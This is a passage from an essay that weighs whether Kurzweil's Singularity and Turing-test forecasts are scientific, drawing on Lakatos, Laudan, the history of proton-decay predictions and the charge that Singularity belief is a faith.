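Kurzweil probably did not lower the estimate to keep "one brain for $1,000" on schedule, as a critic might suspect, because in 2012 the forecast for 2020 had not yet failed. He used the lower figure to promise an earlier date, saying that personal computers would routinely reach 10¹⁴ cps well before the end of the decade. By his own price chart, he missed that date too, though only by a few years.

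Independent estimates also support the figure of 10¹⁴. Moravec got the same number from the retina, and Carlsmith's range for the brain includes it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), Moravec notes that this figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. He meant it for very efficient programs that imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time.

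In 1992 Kurzweil thought that the brain stored 10¹⁴ values, but the theory behind his 2012 estimate predicts that a machine could match it with only about 20 billion bytes, which a good home computer can hold. Building a human-level machine that small would strongly support his theory, but nobody has done it. Today's most capable models need far more memory and do not follow his design. By Lakatos's standard, the change to the theory added new content, but none of it has been confirmed so far.

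Using the lower estimate now to defend the older forecasts would be a different matter. Kurzweil partly does this in the self-interview, where he says that his 2005 book derived a figure of about 10¹⁴ and used a range up to 10¹⁶ to be conservative. That is partly fair, since two of the three estimates in the book were 10¹⁴. But his published date was for the higher figure. A list of his predictions in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives 2020 as the year when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so a computer that reaches 10¹⁴ in 2022 does not fulfil that forecast. His estimate has also moved in the direction that makes his forecasts harder to meet. In his 2024 radio interview he seems to have used 10¹⁵, ten times the figure from 2012.

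A lower estimate for the brain should also move every other date that depends on it. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁴ cps each total 10²⁴ cps. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, one year's new AI chips would provide that much by about 2029. The lower figure therefore makes the crossing claim testable about five years sooner. The 2005 argument for 2045 requires $1,000 to buy the power of all human brains by the mid-2040s. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every sixteen months, it will reach 10²⁴ cps in about 2067, compared with about 2076 for the original 10²⁶. The new brain estimate shortens a delay of about thirty years by only nine.

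Kurzweil still gives 2045, although he has lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power and now describes slower growth in computing. If the date really followed from his calculation, changes this large should have moved it. This is almost the reverse of what Larson complains about, and it is worse for the theory, because a forecaster who moves a date when the evidence changes is at least still using the evidence.

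### The date that experts came round to

Kurzweil's other famous date has done much better. He first predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, when many observers thought that this would never happen. His 2024 book compares the date with later forecasts by other people:

- In a 2018 survey, AI experts collectively expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060.
- While he was writing early drafts of the book, the consensus on Metaculus was somewhere between the 2040s and the 2050s.
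- By May 2022 it had moved to 2029, and it has since been as early as 2026.

Kurzweil jokes that this technically puts him among the people who expect slow progress. In this case, he kept his date while the experts moved theirs by decades. Anyone who thinks moving a date is unscientific would have to criticise the experts, who were right to update when language models improved quickly.

The agreement is evidence that Kurzweil's date was more reasonable than most people thought in 1999. It does not show that he will be right, because forecasters can all be wrong. It also gives limited support to his theory, since the experts were reacting to language models and not to progress in brain scanning. Computerwoche also lists his prediction that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain in 2025, but the year passed without such a computer.

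If a machine does pass by 2029, Kurzweil deserves credit by Lakatos's standard, because the prediction was surprising when he made it. His programme's one other lasting success is his 1992 prediction that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper for many decades, whatever happened to the technology of the day, which has held for more than three decades. The programme's claim of acceleration looks degenerating, because when he replaced the upward-bending curve with a straight line, he only matched his description to prices that anyone could already look up.

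Lakatos set no time limit after which scientists should give up a degenerating programme, because it might still recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit gives no practical advice. A theory that predicts a date avoids some of this difficulty if its supporters accept that date as a limit.

### How physicists kept a theory after the proton failed to decay

Particle physicists have also revised a predicted time after a failure, and few people call them unscientific. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest theory that unites three of the four known forces. It implied that protons, which had seemed stable, decay after an average of very roughly 10³⁰ years. That is far longer than the age of the universe, but physicists can test it by watching many protons at once. A thousand tonnes of water contain about 3 × 10³² protons. If protons lasted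 10³¹ years on average, about thirty of them would decay in that water every year.

In the early 1980s, physicists looked for proton decay by filling a pool in an Ohio salt mine with thousands of tonnes of water and lining it with light detectors. They saw no decays of the predicted kind, which refuted the simplest theory that unites the forces. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since raised the minimum lifetime for that decay above 10³⁴ years. More complicated theories of this type have survived because they allow protons to live longer.

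In these theories, the proton's lifetime grows with the fourth power of the energy at which the forces unite, so an energy ten times higher makes it last 10,000 times longer. Supersymmetry, the idea that every known particle has a heavier partner, raises the energy by roughly that much. Physicists had other reasons to consider it. Around 1990, they measured the three forces precisely and found that their strengths do not quite meet at a single energy in the simplest theory, but do with supersymmetry.

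So the longer lifetime followed from an idea that physicists could test in other ways, and nobody had chosen that lifetime just to escape the failed experiment. They also admitted that the simplest theory was wrong. The newer theories often favour a different kind of decay, so experimenters know what to look for.

This defence can weaken over time. Supersymmetric theories are flexible enough to put the proton's lifetime beyond the reach of any planned detector, and the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator, has found none of the partner particles they predict. A theorist who lengthens the lifetime after every search that finds no decay, and predicts nothing else, is doing what Larson accuses AI forecasters of doing.

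Kurzweil could follow the physicists' better example by saying that the accelerating price curve was wrong, replacing it with steady growth and accepting the date that follows, somewhere around 2070 on his own figures. He would give up a famous date, but his calculation would again support the date he gives. His critics could then test the new theory by checking whether the doubling time stays near sixteen months.

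### Laudan's objection to the question

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that arguments over whether a theory is scientific are mostly a waste of time. In his 1983 essay "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem," he argued that no criterion has ever separated science from everything else. Falsifiability is too broad, because the claim that the Earth is flat can be refuted and would therefore count as scientific. He called "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" hollow phrases that only express emotion, and wanted people to ask how good the evidence for a claim is.

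John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. He argues that evidence supports theories in many complicated ways, and that falsifiability is an attempt to replace them all with one easy test.

In 1982 a judge in Arkansas struck down a law that required schools to teach creationism alongside evolution, partly on the ground that creationism is not falsifiable. Laudan agreed that creationism has no place in science lessons but objected to the reasoning. Creationists claim that the Earth is only thousands of years old, which is testable and false, so a critic who calls their view untestable gives up the best argument against it.

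Larson makes the same mistake in his charge against the Singularity thesis. Price records have shown that Kurzweil's accelerating price curve is wrong, so there is no need to call it unscientific. That label would also hide how much the evidence for different parts of the thesis varies. There is good evidence that computing keeps getting cheaper, but little evidence that people will merge with their machines by 2045.

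Laudan's critics reply that somebody has to draw the line between science and non-science, because schools have limited hours and funding agencies have limited money, and neither can weigh the evidence for every theory from the beginning. That is a fair point about institutions, but someone who only wants to know whether to believe in a Singularity by 2045 doesn't need to draw that line.

### The comparison with religion

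Other critics compare the Singularity thesis to a faith. Popular Science called it science fiction's "faith-based initiative" in *The End Is A.I.* In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) writes that he kept his distance from what he saw as a growing cult because its members sounded nonscientific. Scientists at the BBC then found his own publications on the subject too speculative for a television programme.

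Eden names two academic versions of the charge, both from a volume he helped to edit. In one, Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, asks whether the promise that people will become immortal by copying their minds into software is science or faith. The promise clearly resembles religious hopes, but that doesn't make it false. Whether a copied mind would still be the same person is a serious problem for the promise, regardless of its resemblance to religion.

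Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue more precisely that believers in the Singularity are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. A person can support belief in a weighty, unseen and distant event, such as a miracle, with a logical argument or with observations, and they find that belief in the Singularity has neither. They do not conclude that the Singularity won't happen.

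This argument is about evidence, so new evidence can weaken it. Someone who now expects machines to surpass people at most intellectual work can cite the mathematical results of 2026 and METR's findings at Anthropic, though these do not settle the matter. The charge of fideism remains stronger against people who are certain of a date or of immortality.

Eden replies more broadly that many such critics attack the plots of films in which malevolent robots rise up against humanity, and ignore the careful hypotheses that reject such plots. He argues that calling the whole debate cultish discourages people from examining the claims that deserve scrutiny. This answers the cruder comparisons well, but not Bringsjord and colleagues, who did examine the arguments.

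The comparison with religion often concerns what believers do when a prophecy fails. Mind Matters (2021), in another review of Larson's book, likens the promises of AI to the failed prophecies of the Watchtower Society, the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation. The classic study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They joined a small group near Chicago whose leader, Dorothy Martin, expected a great flood on 21 December 1954. When no flood came, they reported, the members believed more strongly and began seeking converts.

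In 2025 Thomas Kelly re-examined the case using Festinger's newly opened papers and concluded that much of this account was wrong. He found that members had tried to win converts before the date, that most gave up the belief soon after it, and that the researchers had influenced the group. If Kelly is right, the best-known evidence that a failed prophecy strengthens belief is unreliable. Even the original account only described how people cope with being wrong. It could help explain why someone in 2046 still expects the Singularity, but finding out whether that person is mistaken would require evidence about the machines.
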